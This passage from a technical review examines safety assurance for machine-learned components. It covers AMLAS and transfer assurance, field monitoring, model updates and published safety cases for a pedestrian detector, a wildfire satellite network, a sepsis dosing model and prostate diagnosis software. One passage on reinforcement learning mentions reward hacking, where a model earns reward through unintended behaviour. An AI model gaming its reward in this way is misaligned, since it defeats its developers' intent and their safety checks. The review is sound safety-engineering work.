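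The choice of SPI matters at least as much as the formula. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate this SPI, so confidence in the detector would rise. The monitor also counts a frame without cones as a success, so confidence grows even when there is nothing to detect. It also requires the true positions of the cones, which are easy to get in a simulator but not on a vehicle. A team could use the method to trigger investigations, and compare ordinary counts from labelled recordings with a numerical target.

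### Separate estimates for each situation

Shadow operation can supply those counts, because each sign the vehicle passes is a trial of the detector in which a failure harms nobody. *CUBICS* describes a way to use these trials as evidence without hiding the conditions in which the detector performs badly.

Engineers choose the features that matter, such as rain, wind and time of day. If each of these three has two values, there are eight situations. For each situation, the method estimates how reliably the detector works and how often the situation occurs. Each new result updates the reliability estimate for its situation, and therefore the weighted average described earlier. Results from operation can revise both the assumptions about the road and the guarantee in the assume-guarantee contract.

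The researchers first simulated 5,000 trials with known failure rates, starting from no evidence. The eight estimates approached the true rates, and the estimates for rare situations remained the least certain. Because the simulation satisfied every assumption of the method, this result confirms little beyond the calculation itself.

They then applied the method to the YOLO detector described earlier, which found 65.3% of people overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. On the same 10,000 labelled images, it found 57% of bicycles, 66% of trucks and 78% of cars. For all four classes, the pooled calculation understated the uncertainty by a factor of 15 to 25.

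With so few foggy examples, the starting assumption also matters. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimate for people in fog from 22% to 28%, but hardly affected the estimate for clear days. An engineer who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to restrict driving in fog or collect more foggy images.

This test used recorded images in which people had labelled both the objects and the weather. In shadow operation, a vehicle's sensors may not identify the weather with certainty, so *CUBICS* divides each result among the possible situations. If a sensor gives an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, a missed sign adds 0.8 of a miss to the clear-weather estimate and 0.2 to the fog estimate.

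Dividing the results this way can leave a lasting error. For example, the earlier detector misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 2% in fog, and 20% of signs are seen in fog. If the sensor always assigns 80% to the true condition, the estimated miss rate for fog settles at about 1.05%, roughly half the true rate, no matter how much the fleet drives. A labelled sample from each condition would reveal the error.

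*CUBICS* also gives old and new results equal weight. Suppose vehicles have passed 10,000 signs with 10 misses, and then a dirty batch of lenses raises the miss rate to 2%. After another 1,000 signs and 20 more misses, the combined estimate is only 0.27%. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that they count a missed pedestrian close to the vehicle the same as a distant one who is mostly hidden.

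Field data can correct the 2022 probability model's estimate of *q*, the probability that the detector is used outside its scope. The experts had put *q* at 0.0005. If reviewers found 12 out-of-scope signs in a random sample of 6,000, the estimate would rise to 0.002. With the same runtime checks, the highest permitted miss probability would fall from 0.0025 to about 0.0014, even before allowing for sampling error. An unchanged detector that met its target at release might then no longer meet it.

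### Why a small change to the data can void the evidence

When field evidence reveals a weakness, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model. Suppose the team adds 500 photographs of snowy signs to a training set of 100,000. Only 0.5% of the data are new, but the parameters that help the network recognise a snowy sign also affect its output for every other image. Picardi and colleagues point out that nobody can predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model.

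The new model can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls such a case a negative flip. For example, the vehicle may drive past a sign that it used to obey.

As with quantisation, the overall score can hide such losses. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two updates with the same net effect on accuracy, one of which turns 1 correct answer in 10 into an error and the other 3 in 10. A small improvement can also come with a large change in behaviour. Among the language models that *MUSCLE* (2024) compared, versions that improved less on their predecessors had more negative flips. This may not hold for sign detectors, but a team would have to check.

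Retraining replaces the model, so all the test results in the development argument are about a model that is no longer in use. The deployment argument is also weakened, because a monitor that caught many of the old model's errors may catch few of the new one's.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes limiting how an update can change a model's parameters. The method calculates a region around the current parameters in which every model provably meets a stated performance specification. If retraining would move the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back to it. A region that contains only the current parameters is always safe but allows no learning, so the method looks for as large a region as the proof permits.

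The guarantee covers only what the specification requires. If the specification requires 95% accuracy on a set of old images, the updated component can still fail on signs it handled correctly before, as long as overall accuracy stays above 95%. The team also couldn't calculate the region from its verification images and then use the same images as independent evidence.

### York's transfer assurance process

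Under current practice, a team would repeat all of AMLAS for a retrained model and write a new safety case. Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, in which the effort would match the size of the change. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep parts of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. Similarly, the team would keep parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the rest.

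The process starts from a safety case and the monitors derived from it, and then has four steps:

1. **Trigger.** A monitor reports a change that matters to the safety case, or developers want to improve the model.
2. **Impact assessment.** People who understand the safety case work out which claims the change affects and write a change impact report. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this, because it depends on knowing why each monitor exists.
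3. **Choice of response.** The team restricts how the system operates, retrains the model, or does nothing if the safety case still holds.
4. **Partial repetition.** After retraining, the team repeats the affected AMLAS activities and updates the safety case and the monitors.

Suppose a town starts to use stop signs with flashing borders, and reviewers find them in the monthly sample. The impact assessment traces the change to DR2, the requirement that the images show the signs found on UK roads. The claims about data and verification depend on this requirement. The team could restore the safety case quickly by keeping vehicles out of the town, because it would only have to narrow the scope of the case. Retraining becomes more attractive if other towns are likely to adopt the signs.

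For retraining, the team collects and labels photographs of the new signs and relabels some old ones. It has to justify these labels and its choice of photographs, but it may not need to repeat the argument for the historic images. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the frozen parts of the network may not need new assurance work either.

If developers freeze a model's early layers and retrain only the last few, the team still has to rerun all the verification tests, because every image passes through the retrained layers and the answer for any sign can change. But the team can avoid collecting and labelling the images again, which is usually much more work than running the model on stored ones.

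The 2023 paper presents a concept that it does not test on any system. Picardi and colleagues state that no guidance exists on whether to gather more data, relabel the existing data or restrict the scope, and that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns in increments. No published test of the process seems to have followed. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues cited the paper and described the framework for assuring a component throughout its life as ongoing work. A team that adopts the process now would have to develop its own justification for each claim it does not repeat.

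### Which claims survive a change

The argument patterns give some guidance on where to look. The table covers three changes to the stop-sign vehicle, assuming that only one happens at a time:

| Claim | New model | New camera | Wider ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Development argument* | | | |
| The ML requirements are a valid translation (G2.3) | Survives | Recheck, because a pixel may represent a different distance | Redo for the new conditions |
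| The data are sufficient (G3.1) | Survives for old images; justify new ones | Redo the argument that the images match the camera | Add images of the new conditions |
| The model's development is sufficient (G4.1) | Redo | Repeat the internal tests on suitable images | Repeat the internal tests for the new conditions |
| The model meets the ML requirements (G2.2) | Redo | Redo with suitable images | Survives for old conditions; test the new ones |
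| *Deployment argument* | | | |
| Platform differences are harmless (G6.2) | Recheck quantisation and speed | Redo for the camera | Recheck if the hardware will face new heat, cold or vibration |
| Integration tests succeed (G6.3) | Redo | Redo | Survives for old scenarios; add new ones |
| The system tolerates predicted errors (G6.6 in the 2021 pattern) | Redo, because the errors may differ | Redo | Add errors that the new conditions cause |
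| The team manages violated assumptions (G6.4) | Add the new model's assumptions to the log | Update the camera entry and recalibrate image-based monitors | Revise the limits and responses |

A new model invalidates nearly all the results, but the requirements and most of the data argument remain valid. A new camera can invalidate development evidence even without retraining, so a garage or a purchasing department can cause as much rework as the ML developers.

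Widening the ODD can also undermine A1.1, which lies outside both arguments. If the new roads are faster, for example, the team has to recheck the 80 metres in SR1 before it collects any new images.

Changing the model invalidates field data on the old model's miss rates, but not on how often vehicles encounter fog. UL 4600 therefore requires manufacturers to record which version of the system produced each SPI result, and to consider updating the SPIs when the software changes.

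Stored video is more useful than stored results because the team can run the new model on old journeys, excluding footage used for training, and compare its misses with the old model's sign by sign. If the camera has also changed, the old footage may no longer resemble what the detector will receive.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

Tracing a change through a safety case by hand is slow, and several recent proposals would automate parts of the work. In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, when the system changes, engineers collect the claims reopened by failed monitors, along with monitor logs, incident reports and a record of the changes. They classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.

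Every claim has an estimate of the effort needed to replace its evidence. The team uses this estimate and the claim's criticality to decide which claims to repair first and whether to use proof, simulation or manual review. Low-effort checks can run automatically, while people handle the claims with the highest stakes. This part of the framework is still a proposal.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) attaches the evidence to the exact version of a model or data set. Each record lists a property, the metric and its value, the test conditions, the evidence and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the hash, so the old detector's test results couldn't carry over to a retrained one by accident. An automated gate blocks any release whose records don't satisfy a written policy.

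Zhao demonstrated the gate on a system that retrieves documents for a language model to use in its answers, which is very different from a vehicle's perception system. For the stop-sign detector, the gate would prevent clerical mistakes but couldn't check whether the policy was right. If the policy required only a mean average precision of 0.90, the detector would pass with its score of 0.93, even though it fails SR1.

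The rules for combining records need checking too. Zhao suggests that a conservative robustness score for two models that vote might be the lower of their scores, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 would get a combined score of 0.6. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, and their errors fall on different inputs, the combined score could be as low as 0.4.

A contract between components can limit how far a change spreads. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend versioning these contracts and revising them along with the model, the data, the ODD and the evidence from operation. If a new detector meets the contract that the decision software relies on, the argument for that software can stay the same.

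The contract has to include everything that the software relies on, such as the limit on misses in any five frames, which SR1 lacks.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work that links the automated pipelines for training and releasing models to certification, so that a warning from operation can start a new safety evaluation. Automation makes it practical to repeat tests often. It also makes frequent releases tempting, and each release is another chance for something to go wrong. If every update has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous fault that the tests miss, a team that releases weekly has a 65% chance of at least one such fault in a year. (Some regulators let manufacturers agree certain changes in advance, which is a matter for the discussion of how different organisations supply the two arguments.)

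### Models that learn during operation

AMLAS assumes that the model stays fixed between releases, and the transfer assurance proposal covers only offline retraining. If a detector adjusted its own parameters on the road, the development argument would still describe the model as released, so it could no longer support the deployment argument, which would need to cover an untested model.

Such a model changes faster than a team can test it. To rule out a miss probability above 0.002 with 95% confidence, the team needs 1,497 independent signs without a miss. A vehicle that passes 30 signs a day would need 50 days to collect them, but if the model changes every night, the count restarts every day. Pooling results from the fleet doesn't help if each vehicle learns from its own journeys, because 1,000 vehicles would soon be running 1,000 different detectors.

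Another problem is that usually nobody labels the images from the road, so the detector might have to learn from its own outputs. If it overlooked a stop sign, that image would become an example of a scene without a stop sign, and training on it would make the same mistake more likely.

Sharing one updated model across the fleet means the evidence all concerns the same version, but it also exposes every vehicle to any fault in that version. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that shared versions and feedback loops can cause correlated failures across many robots or sites. It adds that one successful update doesn't establish that later ones will be safe.

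It is safer to let a copy of the detector learn in shadow operation while the approved version remains in control. At intervals, the team freezes the copy, verifies it and releases it as a new version. The vehicle still benefits from experience, and the safety case only has to cover a fixed model. The drawback is delay, which matters most when the environment changes quickly.

*Towards Safe World Models* also recommends keeping a configuration that operators can return to. Going back to the previous detector is a good response if the new one has a fault. But if the team retrained the detector because towns had introduced a new stop sign, the old version would miss that sign again, so operators would also have to restore the restriction on routes.

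## What published safety cases show

Four published projects give enough detail to compare the two arguments in practice:

- SMIRK brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. A radar finds an object ahead, and a learned component decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for that component, which runs only in a driving simulator.
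- A wildfire alert system would put a neural network on eight small satellites, which would send down short text alerts instead of large images. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, applied all six stages of AMLAS to the network.
- The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to it.
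- Paige Prostate Suite marks and grades suspected cancer on digital images of prostate biopsies. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, analysed its use in a National Health Service (NHS) hospital in England.

Paterson and colleagues count all four as applications of AMLAS, but Jia and colleagues used their own method for the prostate system and mention AMLAS only as related work on development.

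### Where the requirements came from

Borg and colleagues began with two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They judged that a driver could make up for a miss by braking, but would have no chance to counteract ghost braking. Their main targets apply when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds:

| Quantity | Target |
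|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% |
| Misses in five consecutive images | At most one, in 99% of sequences |
| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 centimetres |

The limit on consecutive images is the kind of requirement that SR1 lacks in the stop-sign example. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians at random, only 95.8% of its sequences would have at most one miss, so it would fail. A detector that always missed the same one in fourteen pedestrians would also fail. If misses are random, a detector can miss at most about 3.3% of pedestrians and still pass, so this target is in effect stricter than the 7% limit.

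Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and the four seconds from an earlier pedestrian-detection system. They checked that four seconds was enough by calculating braking distances at different speeds.

The wildfire team also started from two hazards: missing a real emergency and sending firefighters to a false one. It based its limits on FIRMS, NASA's existing satellite fire-alert service. FIRMS misses about 5% of fires, so the new component has to find at least 95%. In an average month, FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires in the United States and raises about 52 false alerts, so the team set the component's limit at 52 false alerts a month.

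But the team considered deployment only over Oregon. A component that met this limit could give one state as many false alerts as the existing service gives the whole country. Limiting the share of alerts that are false (about 1% for FIRMS) would have avoided the problem. The weakness is in the allocation premise, so testing the network can't reveal it.

For the AI Clinician, the team couldn't write a requirement for the correct dose, because experts don't agree on one. Festor and colleagues instead defined four kinds of decision that are usually dangerous:

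- little or no treatment for a patient with low blood pressure
- the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure
- no fluids for a patient with low blood pressure who probably has too little fluid
- the maximum dose of fluids for a patient who probably has too much already

Engineers can test these requirements on patient records, but the requirements cover only four decisions. A system could avoid all four and still recommend something harmful, such as giving fluids rapidly to a patient with heart failure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a fully developed system would need more requirements.

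### What the development evidence established

The wildfire network was trained on satellite images of South America taken in 2018. On 1,000 internal test images, the team counted eight misses and no false detections, and concluded that the network found 99.2% of fires.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the counts. The eight misses are 0.8% of all the images, but the network can only miss a fire in an image that contains one. If fewer than 160 images contained a fire, the network missed more than 5% of them and failed its requirement.

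The test for false detections was also lenient. Each image has 48 × 48 pixels, and the team counted a false detection only if the predicted and true fire-free areas had an IoU below 0.99. In an image without a fire, the network could therefore mark 23 pixels as burning, about two hectares at 30 metres per pixel, and the team would not count a false detection.

Independent verification was more informative. People from another organisation chose images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies, and the developers didn't know which contained fires. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. It failed on only one of the others, where it put the fire in the wrong place.

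The team had already acknowledged in the data argument that some labels in its source data might mark intense heat in towns as fire, but it accepted a small level of error as normal for a large data set. The network may have learned the same mistake from those labels.

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues conclude that the safety case should list urban areas as a limitation of use. But their robustness requirement includes urban land, and the operating environment includes Oregon's cities. The component can't satisfy its requirements as written until the team fixes the network or narrows the operating environment.

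The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states every four hours and suggests doses for that state. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues added a 30-point penalty, found by trial and error, for each of the four dangerous decisions and retrained the model.

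| | Dangerous decisions | Share of 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model recommended 12% fewer dangerous decisions than the clinicians made, but it still recommended almost 19,000. A penalty makes a decision less likely without ruling it out. Numerical thresholds define all four kinds of dangerous decision, so ordinary software could block them or require a doctor to confirm them.

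The researchers made this comparison on the training data, so it isn't independent verification in the AMLAS sense. The 2.2% also isn't an error rate for doctors. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in 54% of cases of low blood pressure, which suggests that many did so deliberately. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may tolerate low blood pressure in patients who are otherwise fairly well, and may deliberately raise blood pressure after some brain haemorrhages.

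SMIRK's development evidence is the easiest for outsiders to inspect. Borg and colleagues published the software, the model and 185 gigabytes of labelled images, along with the 34 items that AMLAS calls for. The images come from a simulator, which they say particularly limits the value of the negative examples (objects that aren't pedestrians). A real car may encounter many objects that nobody has modelled in the simulator, such as a deer or a loose tarpaulin.

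They also found that people need training to understand how to evaluate an object detector, and that the formula for choosing between candidate models involves important trade-offs. For example, a formula that gives more weight to missed pedestrians will favour a model that brakes more often for pedestrians who aren't there. The whole team, including the people responsible for safety, therefore has to agree on the formula.

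### When a component's actions change its later inputs

Old records can't show what would have happened to a patient on the AI Clinician's doses. More fluid at noon might have changed the blood pressure recorded at four o'clock, and therefore the system's next recommendation. A stop-sign detector doesn't have this problem with stored images, because its answer for one image doesn't affect the next image.

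AMLAS-RL, the version for reinforcement learning that *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* introduced, makes several changes for this reason:

- **Plans instead of data sets.** Engineers write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. These specify such things as the simulator, the starting positions and when a trial ends. As with AMLAS's verification data, the developers don't see the verification plan.
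- **Data requirements for the simulator.** Accuracy now means that the simulator reproduces the real system's behaviour, and completeness that it covers the operating environment. Balance means that training explores widely and returns to important situations.
- **Requirements on behaviour over time.** It is hard to say whether a single action is safe, so the requirements concern whole sequences and largely overlap with those of the system.
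- **A record of the reward function.** The model may find a way to earn reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. An assessor needs the reward function to look for this.
- **Sequences in the erroneous behaviour log.** A crash may result from an action many steps earlier.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones:

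| | Requirement | Internal tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

When the vehicle started near the obstacle, it failed two of its three requirements. The paper therefore recommends returning to stage 3 and only describes what the deployment stage would involve.

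The other results are weaker than they look. With 1,000 internal trials, the vehicle would need about 626 successes, not 602, to show with 95% confidence that it reaches the goal at least 60% of the time. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the test result is an average, so many missions may have exceeded 20 steps even though the average was below 16.

Two formulas in the paper also need correcting. The printed reward function subtracts a negative cost, so it gives the vehicle 10 extra points for hitting the obstacle. The printed formal properties mix up the codes for arrival and collision, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the researchers ran the correct versions. But an assessor would have to catch such mistakes in a real safety case, because proving the wrong property doesn't support the requirement.

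### What the deployment evidence established

The safety cases for SMIRK, the wildfire network and the AI Clinician include no deployment evidence from real operation. Festor and colleagues left deployment testing of the AI Clinician for later, and the other two teams relied on simulation.

Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK as a complete system, including the braking of the simulated car. They varied the scenarios systematically and plan to add a search algorithm that looks for the most dangerous ones. The evidence covers only the simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

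SMIRK also has a runtime monitor, called a safety cage, that rejects a detection if the input doesn't resemble the training data. This can prevent ghost braking for an unfamiliar object. But an alarm from this monitor prevents the car from braking, whereas the stop-sign vehicle would respond to an alarm by slowing down. If a real pedestrian looks unlike those in the training data, the monitor may reject a correct detection and cause a miss. Because the monitor is part of the component, these misses must count toward the 7% limit.

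The wildfire team ran its network in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes as a realistic mission simulator. The images were real satellite pictures of Oregon. The team had hoped to compare the results with FIRMS, but the two sets of satellites had passed over at different times. It therefore judged the 921 detections by eye, using three levels of strictness:

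| Standard | Missed fires | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The component misses few fires by any of these standards. Whether it raises too many false alerts depends on which faint blue pixels a person counts as fire. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues write that the critical result, 96 false alerts, marginally misses the limit of 52 a month, but it is nearly twice the limit. The counts also come from simulated passes over Oregon, not from a month of operation. If the satellites produced the moderate result twice in a month, the 54 false alerts would exceed the limit.

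The prostate system is the only one of the four with evidence from real use. Pathologists examine each slide on a screen and can click a button to see the software's output. If the software suspects cancer, it shows the most suspicious point, a map of suspicious tissue and a grade for how aggressive the cancer looks. Regulators had already approved the product for sale in the UK, so Jia and colleagues concentrated on what could go wrong in the hospital.

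They identified eight hazards. The software can miss a cancer, flag a healthy slide, point to the wrong place, mark too little, too much or the wrong tissue on the map, assign a different grade from the pathologist's, or deliver its results late.

One risk was that a result could be attached to the wrong patient. The hospital didn't want the software to have access to patients' identities, so its systems remove them before sending a slide and match the results to the patient afterwards. To prevent mismatches, the hospital's IT specialists created a unique link for each patient. The other two hospitals in the project connected the software to their systems in different ways, so each needs its own analysis of this risk.

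Jia and colleagues found real examples of four of the hazards. In one case, the software correctly flagged a slide but pointed to healthy tissue, although its map included the tumour, which was 0.6 millimetres across. In an earlier study, before the software had a map, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to "benign" after the software pointed to the wrong place. The map is therefore an important safeguard.

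According to Paterson and colleagues, design had missed the hazard of a map that marks too little tissue. The comparison with the manufacturer's hazard log supports a weaker claim, that the manufacturer had foreseen the general problem but not in enough detail to design a check for each error. The log already had a general entry for errors in measuring or grading cancer, which Jia and colleagues divided into more specific hazards. They call these "more refined" definitions in their results but "new hazards" in their conclusion.

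The conclusion that the risks are acceptable depends heavily on judgement. The team had no data on how often each hazard occurs, so it rated probabilities as low, medium or high from experience. It rated a missed cancer as low probability but put it in the highest severity category, death or permanent harm. The team's risk matrix classes that combination as a moderate risk. If the probability were medium, the risk would be major and the team's rules would require further mitigation. All five of the lowest-level claims in the safety argument still needed evidence from the wider study and the hospital's safety staff.

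The results of that study, Articulate Pro, came out in July 2026. Oxford University Hospitals' *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) calls it one of the first examples of real-time AI use in NHS tissue diagnosis. The study covered 1,613 cases at three centres, and pathologists used the software for 1,049 of them. For 386 patients, they made their own diagnosis before looking at the software's output. After looking at it, they changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 patients (5.4%), and for five (1.3%) the change could have affected treatment.

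These figures establish that the software influences diagnoses in practice, but not how often it misses cancer, because a tumour that both the pathologist and the software overlook doesn't lead to a changed diagnosis. The sample is also small for measuring a rare hazard. Even if none of the 386 patients had suffered a serious error, the study could rule out only an error rate above about 0.8%.

### Comparing the two halves

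Among the AMLAS projects, the development argument usually has more evidence behind it, because a team can complete it without access to a working vehicle, satellite or hospital:

| | Half with more evidence | Evidence from real operation | Who did the assurance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Neither, since both rely on the simulator | None | Swedish research and industry partners |
| Wildfire alerts | Development | None | York and a satellite company |
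| AI Clinician | Development, with data management described in an earlier paper | None | Imperial College London and York |
| Prostate diagnosis | Deployment | Patient examples, then a study at three centres | York, an Oxford hospital and the manufacturer |

Only SMIRK's safety case came from a team that included none of AMLAS's creators. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first comprehensive use of the method by outsiders, and Paterson and colleagues welcome it as impartial evidence. In 2024, other researchers published a safety case for a learned controller on the QCar, a physical test vehicle. They drew on AMLAS and SMIRK, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* notes that they applied only three of AMLAS's stages, after the controller already existed.

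A team can use the method independently without an independent assessor judging the result. The people who formally inspected SMIRK's requirements and data specifications came from the organisations that built it, although the safety case also went through a journal's peer review. In the prostate project, regulators approved the product and the hospital's governance bodies approved its use, but those approvals concerned the software and were not an independent review of the safety argument.

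### Whether the method makes systems safer

A completed safety case shows that a team was able to follow AMLAS. It does not show that the method reduces accidents. The process may also reveal problems, as when separate verification exposed the wildfire network's failure in cities and the delivery vehicle's trouble near obstacles. But a careful team might have run the same tests without AMLAS, and none of these projects compared its component with a similar one built without the method.

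Adoption of AMLAS isn't evidence of safety either. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports that industries around the world use it, and Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues counted more than 1,000 downloads of the guidance by 2023. Paterson and colleagues say it has supported official guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry. They are now evaluating the method through further case studies, which they expect to give qualitative insight into whether it is practical and produces a clear safety case.

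Directly measuring a safety case's effect on accidents would take far more data than the 1,613 total cases in Articulate Pro. If a diagnostic system caused serious harm in 1 case in 10,000 and a safety case halved that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

A more practical experiment would measure how well teams find faults. Researchers could plant known faults in several components, such as test images that also appear in the training data, and ask some teams to use AMLAS and others to use their normal process. If the AMLAS teams found more of the dangerous faults for the same effort, that would be good evidence that the method helps, although it wouldn't show how many accidents the method prevents.

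## When different organisations supply the two arguments

A specialist firm might train the stop-sign detector, a car manufacturer might integrate it, and a taxi company might operate the vehicles. None of them can then complete the safety case alone, because the specialist firm has most of the evidence for the development argument, the manufacturer has the integration tests, and only the taxi company finds out what happens on the road.

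### What has to change hands

The exchange starts before training. If the manufacturer commissions the detector, it gives the developer the ODD and the allocated requirements SR1, SR2 and SR3. If the developer sells a ready-made detector, which ISO 26262 calls a safety element out of context, it has to assume what a vehicle will need. The developer states these assumptions of use, and each manufacturer checks them against its own vehicle. For example, a detector designed to find signs at 80 metres may be unsuitable for a vehicle that travels faster than the developer assumed.

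Other industries have similar documents. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, mention the safety manuals that accompany industrial electronics under IEC 61508 and the "safety application conditions" that railway suppliers provide. For the stop-sign detector, the companies need to exchange at least the following:

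| Information | Stop-sign example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| *Passed forward to the manufacturer and operator* | | |
| ODD | UK roads, with visibility of at least 350 metres | The operator opens a route outside the developer's tests |
| Deployment assumptions | Camera type, processor and software library | A garage fits a different camera |
| Known failures | The detector often misses signs that are more than half hidden | Nobody designs a response |
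| Test conditions | Number of signs, weather and confidence threshold | The manufacturer can't adjust the results for its own roads |
| Monitor specification | What triggers an alarm, how often it is false, and how fast the vehicle must respond | The vehicle responds too late |
| Change notices | The new version number and every sign that only the old version found | The manufacturer relies on test results for the old version |
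| *Passed back to the manufacturer and developer* | | |
| Incidents | Video, speed and software version for each missed sign | The developer can't find the cause |
| Drift | The share of signs seen in fog rises from 5% to 20% | The failure probability in the safety case becomes too low |
| Changes of use | The taxi company starts a night service | The tests no longer represent the journeys |

A developer may refuse to share its training images or the model's parameters, but most of the table requires neither. For example, if the developer reports a single miss rate for all weather, a manufacturer whose vehicles drive in more fog can't work out its own rate. Separate rates for clear weather and fog would solve this without revealing how the developer trained the model.

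The manufacturer can also test the detector on its own images, which the developer has never seen. These tests give the manufacturer independent evidence about performance, but they don't show why the detector fails.

### How a claim ends up with no owner

MLR2 covers signs that are up to 50% hidden. Suppose the developer therefore states that its results don't apply to signs more than half hidden, and the manufacturer copies this into the operating manual as a condition of use. The taxi company checks its routes in March and finds no signs that are more than half hidden. By July, a hedge has grown over most of one sign.

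Each company has followed its own procedures. The developer disclosed the limitation, the manufacturer passed it on and the taxi company checked. But the safety case depends on the claim that the vehicles never encounter a stop sign more than half hidden, and nobody has had evidence for that claim since March. A contract may settle who pays after a collision without making anyone responsible for inspecting the hedges that can hide signs.

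The deployment assumptions log described earlier names a person responsible for each entry. When that person works for another company, that company should also agree in writing to check the assumption, state how often, and confirm that it has the means. If the taxi company replies that it can't inspect every sign each month, the manufacturer learns before release that the vehicle needs another safeguard, such as a map of stop signs.

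Small losses at each handover add up. If a detector has 40 assumptions, and each has a 95% chance of being passed on at each of two handovers, about four will be lost on average. The chance that all 40 reach the operator is about 2%.

Information can also get lost between the operators and the developer. Suppose 20 taxi companies each have one vehicle that misses a sign with a reflective border. Each company may treat its case as a one-off, while a developer that received all 20 reports would see the pattern. The developer also needs to know how many such signs the vehicles passed, because 20 misses among 1,000 signs is a serious problem, but 20 among a million may not be.

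*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies of tools and processes for managing models in use, and found that these tools and processes rarely connect warnings from operation with the model's development records, the people accountable and the evidence of compliance. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them under realistic operating conditions.

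### Rules for road vehicles and aircraft

Standards and regulations assign some of these duties. The table includes ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, and the change control plans of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Rules | Half they specify in more detail | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Development | Published in 2024 |
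| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Deployment | Published and voluntary |
| EASA's AI rules, for aviation | Development | First proposal not yet final |
| ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation | Development | The committee's target for publication was June 2026 |
| FDA change control plans, for medical devices | Development, repeated after release | Final guidance available |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Development | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

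Most of them concentrate on development, probably because a regulator can more easily examine one developer's records before approval than supervise every operator afterwards.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, developers should derive AI safety requirements partly from weaknesses found in operation. Developers can do this only if operators report those weaknesses.

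ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and assigned them to the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that this hasn't happened for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in limited conditions and ask a human to take over outside them. A developer could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still build a detector to the wrong requirement. The fault would then lie in the allocation premise, which is the manufacturer's responsibility.

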